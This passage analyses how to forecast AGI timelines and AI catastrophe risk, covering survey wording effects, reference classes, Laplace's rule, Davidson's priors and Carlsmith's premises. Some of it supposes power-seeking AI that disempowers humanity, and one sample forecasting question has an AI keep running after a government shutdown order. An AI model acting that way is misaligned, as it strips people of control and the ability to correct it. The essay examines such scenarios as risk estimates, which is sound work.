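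The form of the question affects the forecast even when the event stays the same. Half the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The others gave the probability that it would be feasible after 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% point was 17 years away (about 2040) for the first group and 34 years away (about 2057) for the second. Respondents got one version or the other at random, so the difference comes from the format.

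The survey is still useful despite this flaw, because the direction in which its dates moved deserves much more trust than either date. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the full-automation date 48 years earlier. Grace and colleagues found a statistically significant shift in each when they looked only at respondents asked for years. Answers to a flawed question can still show a change of opinion if the flaw stays the same.

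AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought* presents a newer wave of the survey, from 2024. AI Impacts keeps its questions nearly identical from year to year, which is right for tracking opinion but leaves the new survey with the same ambiguity as the earlier ones.

### Definitions of general AI that someone could check

Some people doubt that any wording would help, because general intelligence isn't a single threshold. Abilities advance unevenly, so an AI might be far better than people at mathematics but bad at plumbing, and any date chosen for when it became "general" seems arbitrary. The order in which abilities arrive is also hard to predict. The 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems, but AI already produces such theorems.

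"All tasks" remains well defined however uneven progress is, because it refers to the day AI can do the last task. This is the usual reply, and it is logically correct but not much use in practice.

A single counterexample can show that HLMI hasn't arrived, but confirming that it has would require checking every task, and no complete list exists. One difficult task can also delay the date by decades. If machines master 95 of 100 tasks by 2035 and the last one in 2090, the "every task" date is 2090, even though almost everything people care about had happened by 2035.

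*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition that avoids both difficulties. Machines must collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The relevant tasks are those listed in O\*NET, an occupational database. Two people could check the same list, though they might still disagree about whether a minor task counts as much as a major one. Another solution is to forecast the automation of a single job, as the AI Futures Project does with its automated coder.

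Forecasting platforms need criteria that settle a question. Sarma and colleagues mention that Metaculus resolves its questions on "weak" and "strong" general AI by ability thresholds, some of which involve robotics. Such thresholds make disputes less likely, but an AI could pass every listed test and still lack the ability people have in mind. It might be unable to do most jobs, for example, so a Metaculus date of 2030 and a survey date of 2047 don't necessarily conflict.

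One of LEAP's questions is less closely tied to what AI can do. The Forecasting Research Institute described several scenarios for AI in 2030, from slow to rapid progress, and asked panelists what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the closest match. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected to this interpretation, and the Institute corrected its report, according to an update in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

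The correction matters because a share of votes isn't a probability. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel calls it rapid. And since panelists pick the *closest* scenario, "rapid" can get the most votes even if AI lacks some of the abilities in that scenario's description.

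### What counts as a catastrophe

Forecasts of catastrophe use similar-sounding terms for different events. Extinction means that no humans are left. Existential catastrophe includes both extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Disempowerment means that people lose control of their future, though they may be alive and even comfortable. LEAP's threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity.

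If AI permanently took over every important decision without killing anyone, humanity would be disempowered, and many people would call that an existential catastrophe, but it wouldn't meet LEAP's threshold. A pandemic engineered with AI that killed a fifth of humanity would meet the threshold, but it wouldn't be an existential catastrophe if civilisation fully recovered. So even if the dates matched, LEAP's 2% would be neither an upper nor a lower bound for estimates of existential catastrophe such as Carlsmith's.

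Careful forecasters should give different numbers for different events. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and of extinction from AI at 0.38%, which makes sense because extinction is only one kind of catastrophe. The AI Impacts respondents were less orderly:

| Event in the 2023 survey | Respondents | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
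| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |

The full phrase in the last three rows is "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Losing control of AI is one way for AI advances to cause that, so the event in the last row can't be more likely than the one in the second, yet the last row's median is twice as high. The inconsistency is smaller than it looks because respondents favour round numbers. When 47% of people answer 10% or more, the median is 5%; when 51% do, it is 10%. A difference of four percentage points, which could be partly chance, has doubled the median.

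The "extremely bad" wording produced a mean answer of 9%, lower than the 16.2% that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives for the second row. The answer should have been higher, because the wording assumes that HLMI exists and seems to cover more outcomes, giving extinction only as an example. A likely reason for the lower figure is that respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Some may also not consider disempowerment extremely bad.

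It is also unknown how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. AI Impacts acknowledges this and says some evidence suggests the fraction is low, since several respondents wrote in about other disasters. Calling the 5% a "risk of extinction" in a headline therefore overstates what respondents said.

Much larger effects are possible. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public gave a median extinction risk of 5% when asked for a percentage. Others saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents are so easily influenced. It argues that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million risk and wants a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that researchers who have thought a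 lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. Both points are reasonable, but AI Impacts could settle this by giving a random subset of researchers the "1 in X" version.

Individual forecasters' estimates are conflated in the same way. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) writes that a warning from the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris "echoes" Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction within a decade. But Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI would prevent people from living normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage such as a major war. If such a war left most people alive, the event Shlegeris described would have happened, but Hubinger's forecast would still be unresolved.

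### Rewriting a vague warning

Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" that people will lose control of AI "in the very near term", and that the loss will be catastrophic and irreversible, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Readers could take "meaningful" as 1% or 30%, and "very near term" as six months or five years. "Irreversible" is harder still, because nobody can confirm that control will never return. A version that strangers could resolve might read:

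> By 31 December 2028, will an AI system have kept running for 90 consecutive days after its developer and a national government publicly ordered its shutdown, and have caused at least one million deaths during that time?

The criteria would name three organisations in advance and require two of them to agree on the cause of the deaths. They would also exclude systems that people deliberately keep running, since otherwise anyone could satisfy the first half of the question by refusing to delete a downloaded model.

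The answer to the rewritten question would still be yes if people regained control on day 91, even though the loss was reversible. The answer would be no if an AI gained power so quietly that no government ever ordered a shutdown, which may be one of the cases Christiano fears. Covering that case would take a second question with its own observable sign. The date and the death toll are also only guesses at what Christiano meant, and only he can replace "meaningful" with a number.

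## Base rates for an event without precedent

The usual advice to forecasters is to start with a base rate and adjust for whatever is unusual about the case. In 1993 Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued that this "outside view" gives more realistic estimates than reasoning from the details of the case. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner later reported that the best forecasters typically start this way. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, cites both when applying the method to AI, and argues that a new problem calls for an approach that has worked where people could check the results.

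That experience comes mostly from questions where forecasters could find a reasonable set of past cases. With AI, they disagree about which cases are comparable.

### What to compare AI with

Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a 60-year-old who smokes and runs marathons will die within ten years. Smokers and marathon runners die at different rates. Smokers who run marathons are a closer match, but there are few of them, and the closest match is a class containing only this customer, which has no past deaths from which to estimate a rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and John Venn described it in the nineteenth century.

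Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects not only accounts that define probability as a frequency but also their rivals, including those that treat it as a degree of belief, if they are to offer any guidance on what to believe. On his view, a probability is always relative to some class or condition, so no single number is the "real" one, but a person who has to act still needs to decide which to use.

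Insurers can tolerate the reference class problem because they make thousands of predictions and can check whether the errors balance out. Extinction caused by AI is an individual case, and *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can't solve the problem for individual cases, although making many predictions at once eases it.

Freitas-Groff collected several classes and worked out what each implies for human extinction in the fifty years after superhuman AI arrives:

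| AI compared with | What is counted | Average 50-year rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Estimated chance that each kills everyone | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |
| AI systems so far | Serious incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects | 2.3% | Almost 0 to 59% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Human extinctions (none so far) | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
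| Newly arrived, more capable species | Other species that die out | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |

The highest average among the reference classes is about 1,200 times the lowest. Averaging across the classes doesn't help much, since Freitas-Groff gets about 4% from an ordinary weighted mean and 0.03% from a geometric mean, which gives high values less influence. The choice of event also matters, since the averages for AI gaining control of humanity's resources are much higher, at 16% to 26%.

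A single reference class can also give very different base rates from the same fossil evidence, depending on which species it includes. About half of all species of megafauna (large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived, so the rate is 50% if the comparison is with humans alone. As far as Freitas-Groff knows, no other great ape has done anything similar, so averaging over the eight living species of great ape gives 6.25%. Averaging over all 450 or so species of primate gives 0.11%.

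The figure for inventions also depends on how many are counted. No invention has wiped out humanity, so the rate comes entirely from an initial assumption and the number of inventions on the list. Under the assumption Freitas-Groff uses, seven threatening inventions without an extinction would imply about a 6% chance that the next one causes extinction, and 81 would imply 0.6%. Nobody could be around to record a human extinction, so a record of zero is less reassuring than it looks.

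Low rates can also mislead when they are extrapolated far beyond the data. As a demonstration, the blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, extended the trend from a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to an attack that kills everyone, and got a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction over fifty years. titotal advises readers not to take this figure very seriously, because the data cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths and the extrapolation adds seven more. A similar exercise with deaths caused by AI would probably also give a tiny number, but it would describe current AI, not the systems people are worried about.

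Catastrophes short of human extinction have a historical record from which base rates can be estimated. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* finds 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. For events that killed at least 10%, the rate is 0.2% a year, or about 5% between now and 2050. The expert panel's 2% for an AI catastrophe of that size is therefore not unreasonable compared with the historical rate for all causes. But 0.2% a year over five centuries is roughly one event, and a standard 95% interval for a rate estimated from one event would put the chance by 2050 between 0.1% and 23%. The history of plagues and wars also doesn't show how much risk a new cause adds.

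Contact between unequal powers is a more vivid comparison. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three small European forces that gained control of large territories or trade routes in the early sixteenth century. Kokotajlo, who isn't a historian, says that the cases prove nothing about AI, and critics have pointed out that smallpox was responsible for much of the conquest in the Americas. The cases show that a small force can sometimes defeat a much larger society. They can't give a success rate because that would also require counting failures, such as Pánfilo de Narváez's expedition to Florida in 1528, from which four of about 300 men came back.

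Having so many candidate reference classes invites what Freitas-Groff calls "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing the comparison it favours. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise still shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a high or low number. It also shows how far the specific evidence about AI has to move the estimate. Someone who starts at 4% and ends at 10% is claiming that this evidence is 2.7 times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't. For someone who starts at 0.03% to reach 10%, the evidence would have to be about 370 times as likely. If forecasters published both their starting point and the size of their adjustment, critics could dispute specific numbers even if nobody agreed on the reference class.

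### Seventy years without success

Earlier failed forecasts are a poor guide to AI timelines, because until human-level AI arrives, every forecast that it would already be here is bound to be wrong, just as every forecast that powered flight would arrive before 1903 was wrong. One such failure came from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, who predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Todd's review found that recent forecasts have also missed in the other direction, with advances coming sooner than predicted. The early failures are more useful for estimating how much seventy years of trying without success should lower expectations for the next ten.

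Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this kind of question. Imagine someone who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen on each of the past $n$ days. Laplace assumed that it has the same unknown chance $p$ of rising every day, and that before the first day every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After $s$ successes in $n$ trials, the probability of success on the next trial is

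$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

AI research as a field dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Counting each year since then as a failed attempt to build AGI gives $n=70$ and $s=0$, so the chance of success next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. For the next ten years, multiply the chances of failing each time:

$$\frac{71}{72}\times\frac{72}{73}\times\cdots\times\frac{80}{81}=\frac{71}{81}$$

The chance of at least one success is therefore 10/81, or 12.3%.

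Applied in 1956, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, treats this as the rule's main flaw. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and people knew that before anyone started work on AI. The rule ignores this knowledge and lowers the probability only as years pass without success, so its forecasts are still too high today.

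Davidson keeps the idea of repeated trials but lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

- the chance of success on the first trial
- how quickly failures should change that estimate
- when to start counting
- what counts as a trial

By AGI, Davidson means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. If the first-trial probability is $1/N$ and the other inputs stay as in Laplace's rule, then after $n$ failures the chance of success within the next $k$ trials is

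$$\frac{k}{N+n+k-1}$$

Laplace's rule is the case $N=2$. The table shows how much the first-trial probability matters. Its last column applies the formula to the number of failed years as of the end of 2026.

| First-trial probability | AGI in the first ten years, judged in 1956 | AGI by 2036, judged at the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, judged at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 20% | 12.3% |
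| 1/50 | 17% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 4% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Davidson's best guess for a first-trial probability, about 1/300, comes from reference classes. Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build suggest between 1/300 and 1/50. Transformative technologies suggest less than 1/130, assuming there have been two in history. Notable mathematical conjectures suggest about 1/170. Davidson calls all these arguments "fairly weak". The estimate still depends on the choice of reference class, but that choice now affects one visible number that readers can change.

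One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the report, objected that a "first trial" with a definite probability makes no sense, and called the method useless. The guide's original version, Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), does describe AGI development as a sequence of trials, which nobody takes literally. But a first-trial probability of 1/300 can be stated more plainly as even odds of success within 299 years of starting, which someone could have believed in 1956. Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after about fifty years their yearly chances of success were within a factor of two of the simple model's.

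The more serious weakness, which Davidson acknowledges, is that the model ignores how close AI has come to AGI. It treats the years from 2020 to 2026 as six more failures and lowers the yearly chance of AGI accordingly, although AI improved enormously in that time. Its estimate is an acceptable starting point if the forecaster then adjusts it, but would be a bad final answer.

### Counting researchers or computers instead of years

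A year of AI research in 2020 involved far more people and machines than a year in 1960, so Davidson also defines trials in other ways. One such trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. Davidson takes 4.3% a year as normal growth in research, because American research as a whole has grown at that rate, and uses about 11% for AI, based on the number of published papers.

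At those rates, each calendar year of AI research counts as about 2.5 years of research in a typical field. The 64 years up to 2020 count as 159 typical years without success, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40 more typical years of attempts. With $N=300$, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/498, or 8%, double the 4% from counting calendar years.

Faster growth adds to the past failures as well as the future attempts. Under Laplace's rule the two effects cancel, and the answer stays at 20%. Davidson's answer rises because most of the doubt comes from the initial probability of 1 in 300, which doesn't grow with the research.

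The other kind of trial is a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Davidson assumed that computing would become a hundred times cheaper between 2020 and 2036. GPT-3, the leading system of 2020, had cost about $4.6 million to train. With the same initial doubt, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% if the largest project by then spends $100 million and 13% if it spends $100 billion. The central estimate rises to 15%, mainly because Davidson gives half the weight to counting trials from a later date. If AGI needs roughly as much computing power as a human brain, failures from the decades when nobody could afford that much are weak evidence of its difficulty.

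Davidson's central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 are 4% counting years, 8% counting researchers and 15% counting computing power. Combining them, with some allowance for AGI being impossible, gives 8%, and other inputs that Davidson finds plausible give 1% to 18%. One of the spending assumptions is already out of date. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so spending reached the lower assumed figure 13 years early.

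### The conservative forecast when the trend is steep

Armstrong's Golden Rule is to be conservative, but a forecaster could cite it for either the 4% or the 15%. Counting years is a kind of no-change forecast, because it gives a future year no more weight than a past one, while counting computing power continues a trend. Under the rule, a conservative forecast has to be consistent with what people know. Since they know that the resources going into AI have grown very fast, continuing the trend is the more conservative choice for the next few years.

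The recent growth in AI spending can't continue for long. Davidson notes that spending on the largest projects rose more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. At that pace, GPT-3's $4.6 million would become $46 trillion by 2034, more than the United States produces in a year. The Golden Rule also advises modifying a trend when forecasting further ahead than the data go back. A conservative forecast for 2036 would therefore assume that growth continues but slows, and a forecast for 2100 should give the recent trend very little weight.

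The growth in computing power may help forecasters estimate when very capable AI will arrive, but it is much less useful for estimating the risk of catastrophe, because it doesn't show what such AI would do. To estimate that risk, forecasters have to go back to comparisons with species, inventions and conquistadors, and the choice of comparison can change the answer a thousandfold.

### Whether such uncertain numbers can guide policy

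Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of the case for urgent action, think governments should disregard these probabilities. They have no objection to researchers or companies using them. Their argument, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, runs roughly as follows:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, so it must be able to explain any probability it relies on.
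2. A forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, from a theory, or by personal judgment backed by a track record.
3. No past cases resemble extinction caused by AI closely enough.
4. No accepted theory allows anyone to calculate its probability.
5. That leaves personal judgment, and nobody can tell whose judgment to trust.
6. Governments therefore shouldn't base policy on these probabilities.

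Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about past cases is mostly right. Tetlock has argued that even apparently unique events belong to some class. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but forecasters could compare it with failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for geopolitics but say that human extinction from AI is much less like anything in the historical record. They go too far in saying that the proposed classes tell us nothing about losing control of AI, since the fate of other species is some evidence about what happens when a more capable one arrives. But a government could hardly justify restricting people's freedom by citing a range from 0.005% to 6.7%.

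The lack of a theory is harder to dispute. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur and how much damage they would do. Nothing comparable exists for AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores the pathways by which AI might cause a civilisation-scale catastrophe, but states that the scores provide "no calibrated mapping" to a probability.

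Narayanan and Kapoor point to the wide spread of judgments in the 2022 tournament, where the middle half of AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI anywhere from 0.25% to 12%. They also argue that a track record can't reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They compare a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with the log score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

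These figures are so large because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, which is avoidable. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only where the true probability is below 1%, and most of the noise cancels. About 100,000 questions are then enough under either rule, or about a thousand if every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%. A cruder test needs even fewer. If someone correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens. Exaggerating small risks is therefore detectable in principle. But the fifth step still holds, because nobody can show that a forecaster who does well on a thousand unlikely events with known outcomes would also do well on AI extinction.

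Narayanan and Kapoor add several reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI is immensely powerful are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. titotal gives an example of another error, in which a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within fifty years at 5%, when the scientific estimate is about 0.007%. He chooses 5% because anything lower would feel overconfident.

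Ignorance doesn't justify a low estimate either. A reader commented beneath the essay that uncertainty "cuts both ways", and questioned its confident claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. The essay had set aside the reasons why estimates might be too low, on the grounds that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. Placing the burden there is defensible as a view about political legitimacy, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

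The argument is weakest in its final step, from calling the estimates unreliable to calling them useless. Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give numbers use words instead, and words are vaguer. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and they say that a 15% estimate is about a thousand times too high to count as techno-optimism, which implies a threshold near 0.015%. Numbers also let readers follow changes of opinion. Metaculus forecasters gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before it began, although there was no agreed reference class. This is one success on a question that resolved quickly, so it supports the practice of giving numbers more than it supports any estimate of extinction risk.

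Governments also can't avoid choosing a policy on AI, because doing nothing is a policy too. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned against launching in 1986. It argues that officials have to work with contested expert judgments. One objection is that anyone could then block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. The paper responds by appealing to the expertise of those raising the alarm, but that helps less with AI, where experts disagree so widely.

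One way to use an uncertain probability is to try several values and see whether the decision changes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models agreements to restrain AI development, using a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. The figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The paper labels it a scenario input, not an estimate, and also reports results for 25%.

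How precise an estimate a government needs depends on the policy it is considering. Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, and a $10 billion safety programme would cut its probability by a tenth. The programme is worth its cost if the probability is above 0.1%, so it is justified under both the expert panel's 2% and the AI forecasters' 6%. If halting AI development cost $10 trillion and removed the risk entirely, it would be worthwhile only above 10%. These costs are invented, but more generally, rough estimates may be good enough to justify cheap precautions, while the case for a halt would depend on differences between forecasters that nobody can yet resolve.

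## Catastrophe estimates built from chains of conditions

When forecasters can't agree on a base rate, they can still split the question into parts, estimate each part, and combine the estimates. This method, called decomposition, should at least show which part they disagree about. Some timeline models use it to estimate dates, and Joe Carlsmith used it to estimate the risk of catastrophe by multiplying six probabilities. Forecasting researchers generally think well of decomposition, but their experiments show that it can also make estimates much worse.

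### When splitting a question helps

*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) describes an experiment in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates of ten quantities, some directly and some in parts. For the number of car accidents in the United States each year, the typical error was a factor of 93 when people guessed directly and less than two when they estimated the parts and multiplied them.

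Decomposition reduced the error for five of the six quantities with seven or more digits, but increased it for three of the four smaller ones. The worst case was the number of Argentines who move to the United States each year, where direct guesses were off by a factor of 5 and decomposed ones by a factor of 47. The parts of that problem were no easier to estimate than the answer. Participants typically got one part, the population of the United States, wrong by a factor of two.

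MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on large quantities as roughly 20-fold, but they calculated it by subtracting one error factor from another. By that method, going from a factor of 30 to a factor of 10 counts as a 20-fold improvement, when it is really threefold. Dividing instead gives errors about one and a half times as big on the small quantities and a typical improvement of about fourfold on the large ones, which is still a lot for a technique that takes so little effort.

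They conclude that decomposition works when the answer is very uncertain, the parts are easier to estimate than the whole, and the errors in the parts aren't all in the same direction. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. With six such parts, the product is about three times the true value. MacGregor's handbook chapter, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, repeats the warning that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

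An AI catastrophe is uncertain enough to qualify, but these experiments support using decomposition for AI risk only by analogy. Participants estimated facts from almanacs, such as the world's wheat harvest, and all the extreme answers were very large numbers. Nobody had to estimate a small probability of something that has never happened.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers one kind of catastrophe, in which people lose control of AI systems that then take power from humanity. The systems in question can make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power would do for them, and beat the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or military strategy. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, and gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

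| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
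| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises raises the final estimate to 12%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.8%. Hardly anyone can tell by introspection whether they believe something at 65% or at 75%, so people can't reliably use a chain like this to distinguish a 2% risk from a 12% risk. Carlsmith acknowledges this uncertainty. He got anything from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises, and he says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

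In 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10% without giving new probabilities for the premises. If he had changed only the fifth, he would have had to raise it from 40% to nearly 80%. Readers can't tell whether he did that or made smaller changes to several premises, so they can't check the revision as they could the original.

The chain makes it easy for readers to substitute their own probabilities. Someone who now considers the first premise certain can set it to 100% and get 7.9%. But the third premise probably needs a higher number too, because researchers have less time to make such systems safe if they arrive in 2030 instead of 2065.

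### What the reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects probabilities from twelve of them. Their overall estimates range from about one in five million to more than 77%, with a median just under 3%.

In 2023 he added the forecasts of 21 superforecasters recruited by the forecasting company Good Judgment. They first worked alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in, and updated their answers. The table compares their final medians with the answers of Carlsmith and three of the reviewers:

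| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Overall estimate given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |

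Aschenbrenner's estimate is 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's 5%, but they assign the same probabilities to premises 2, 3 and 4. They differ only on when the systems will arrive, whether people could stop them, and how bad it would be if they couldn't. Decomposition is useful here because the totals alone would not reveal where the two disagree.

Decomposing the estimate into premises doesn't seem to have brought the reviewers any closer together. The middle half of their answers spans a factor of about four at most on any single premise, but nearly 50 on the overall estimate. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament, who estimated the probability of extinction by 2100 directly, had almost the same spread (0.25% to 12%). These were different people answering a different question, so the comparison is rough. Still, the reviewers' estimates show no sign of the narrowing found in MacGregor and Armstrong's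 experiment, where decomposition reduced the range of answers for four of the six large quantities.

The superforecasters found the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did and the last three much less likely. They expected people to build dangerous systems but also to keep them from taking over. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith says he moved only somewhat towards their view, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and their record on long-range questions is less proven. He adds that the sixth premise is mostly about ethics, where forecasting skill may not help. That is a fair point, but replacing their 40% for that premise with his 95% only raises the product of their six estimates from 0.2% to 0.5%.

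### The multiple-stage fallacy

The superforecasters' overall estimate is five times the product of their own answers. Some of that gap arises because the product of a group's median answers need not match what any member believes. But some individuals' estimates also differed from the product of their own answers. Most of the 21 were close, but one gave an overall estimate of 15% with answers that multiply to 0.4%, and another gave 5% with answers that multiply to 0.007%. These two either had other routes to catastrophe in mind or didn't believe the answers they gave.

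In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, warns readers against using such chains at all and says he has never used one. He argues that almost anything looks unlikely if you list enough stages and multiply their probabilities. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online reference work, illustrates this with a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

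The main error was to underestimate how much the steps depended on the same causes. Suppose that the AI industry is equally likely to be careless or careful, and that a catastrophe requires two steps. In a careless industry each step has a 90% chance, and in a careful one each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and a forecaster who multiplies 50% by 50% gets 25%. The right answer is 41%, the average of 81% for a careless industry and 1% for a careful one. If the first step has happened, the industry is probably careless, so the second step has an 82% chance.

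Arbital acknowledges that Silver knew he needed conditional probabilities. These are hard to estimate because people who only imagine Trump winning four stages change their minds much less than people who watch him do it. Arbital also accepts that a low forecast in August 2015 may have been reasonable. Critics chose this single case because the forecast failed, so it is little evidence of how often chains of conditions produce misleading estimates.

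The usual defence is that a careful forecaster does condition each probability on the earlier steps. When Yudkowsky criticised the programmer Jeff Kaufman for a similar calculation about cryonics, Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that all his probabilities were conditional and that the approach is probably a good one in general. Carlsmith's probabilities were conditional too. Using conditional probabilities answers the charge of using the wrong formula, but it can't show that a forecaster conditioned enough. Carlsmith seems to have had doubts about this. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, an exchange with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he says he has been thinking about revising the fifth premise, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage may overlap more than he had assumed with worlds where humanity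 loses all power.

Soares himself objects that the number of steps can determine the answer, whatever the subject. Someone trying to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, so $n$ steps produce an answer near $1/2^n$, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. He finds it suspicious that Carlsmith's 5% falls between these two figures.

Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. If the estimate depended mainly on the number of premises, halving that number should have changed it more. But he had already spent a long time with the six-premise version and was trying to keep his numbers consistent, so the similar result is weak evidence that the number doesn't matter much. A fairer test would randomly assign people to use either three premises or six.

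A small survey offers a bit more evidence, though I wouldn't rely on it. Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, put an adapted version of the premises to 42 people interested in the subject. Multiplying their average answers gave 18.7%, while their average direct estimate was 23.2%. The chain therefore lowered the estimate by about a fifth, far less than Soares's argument would suggest.

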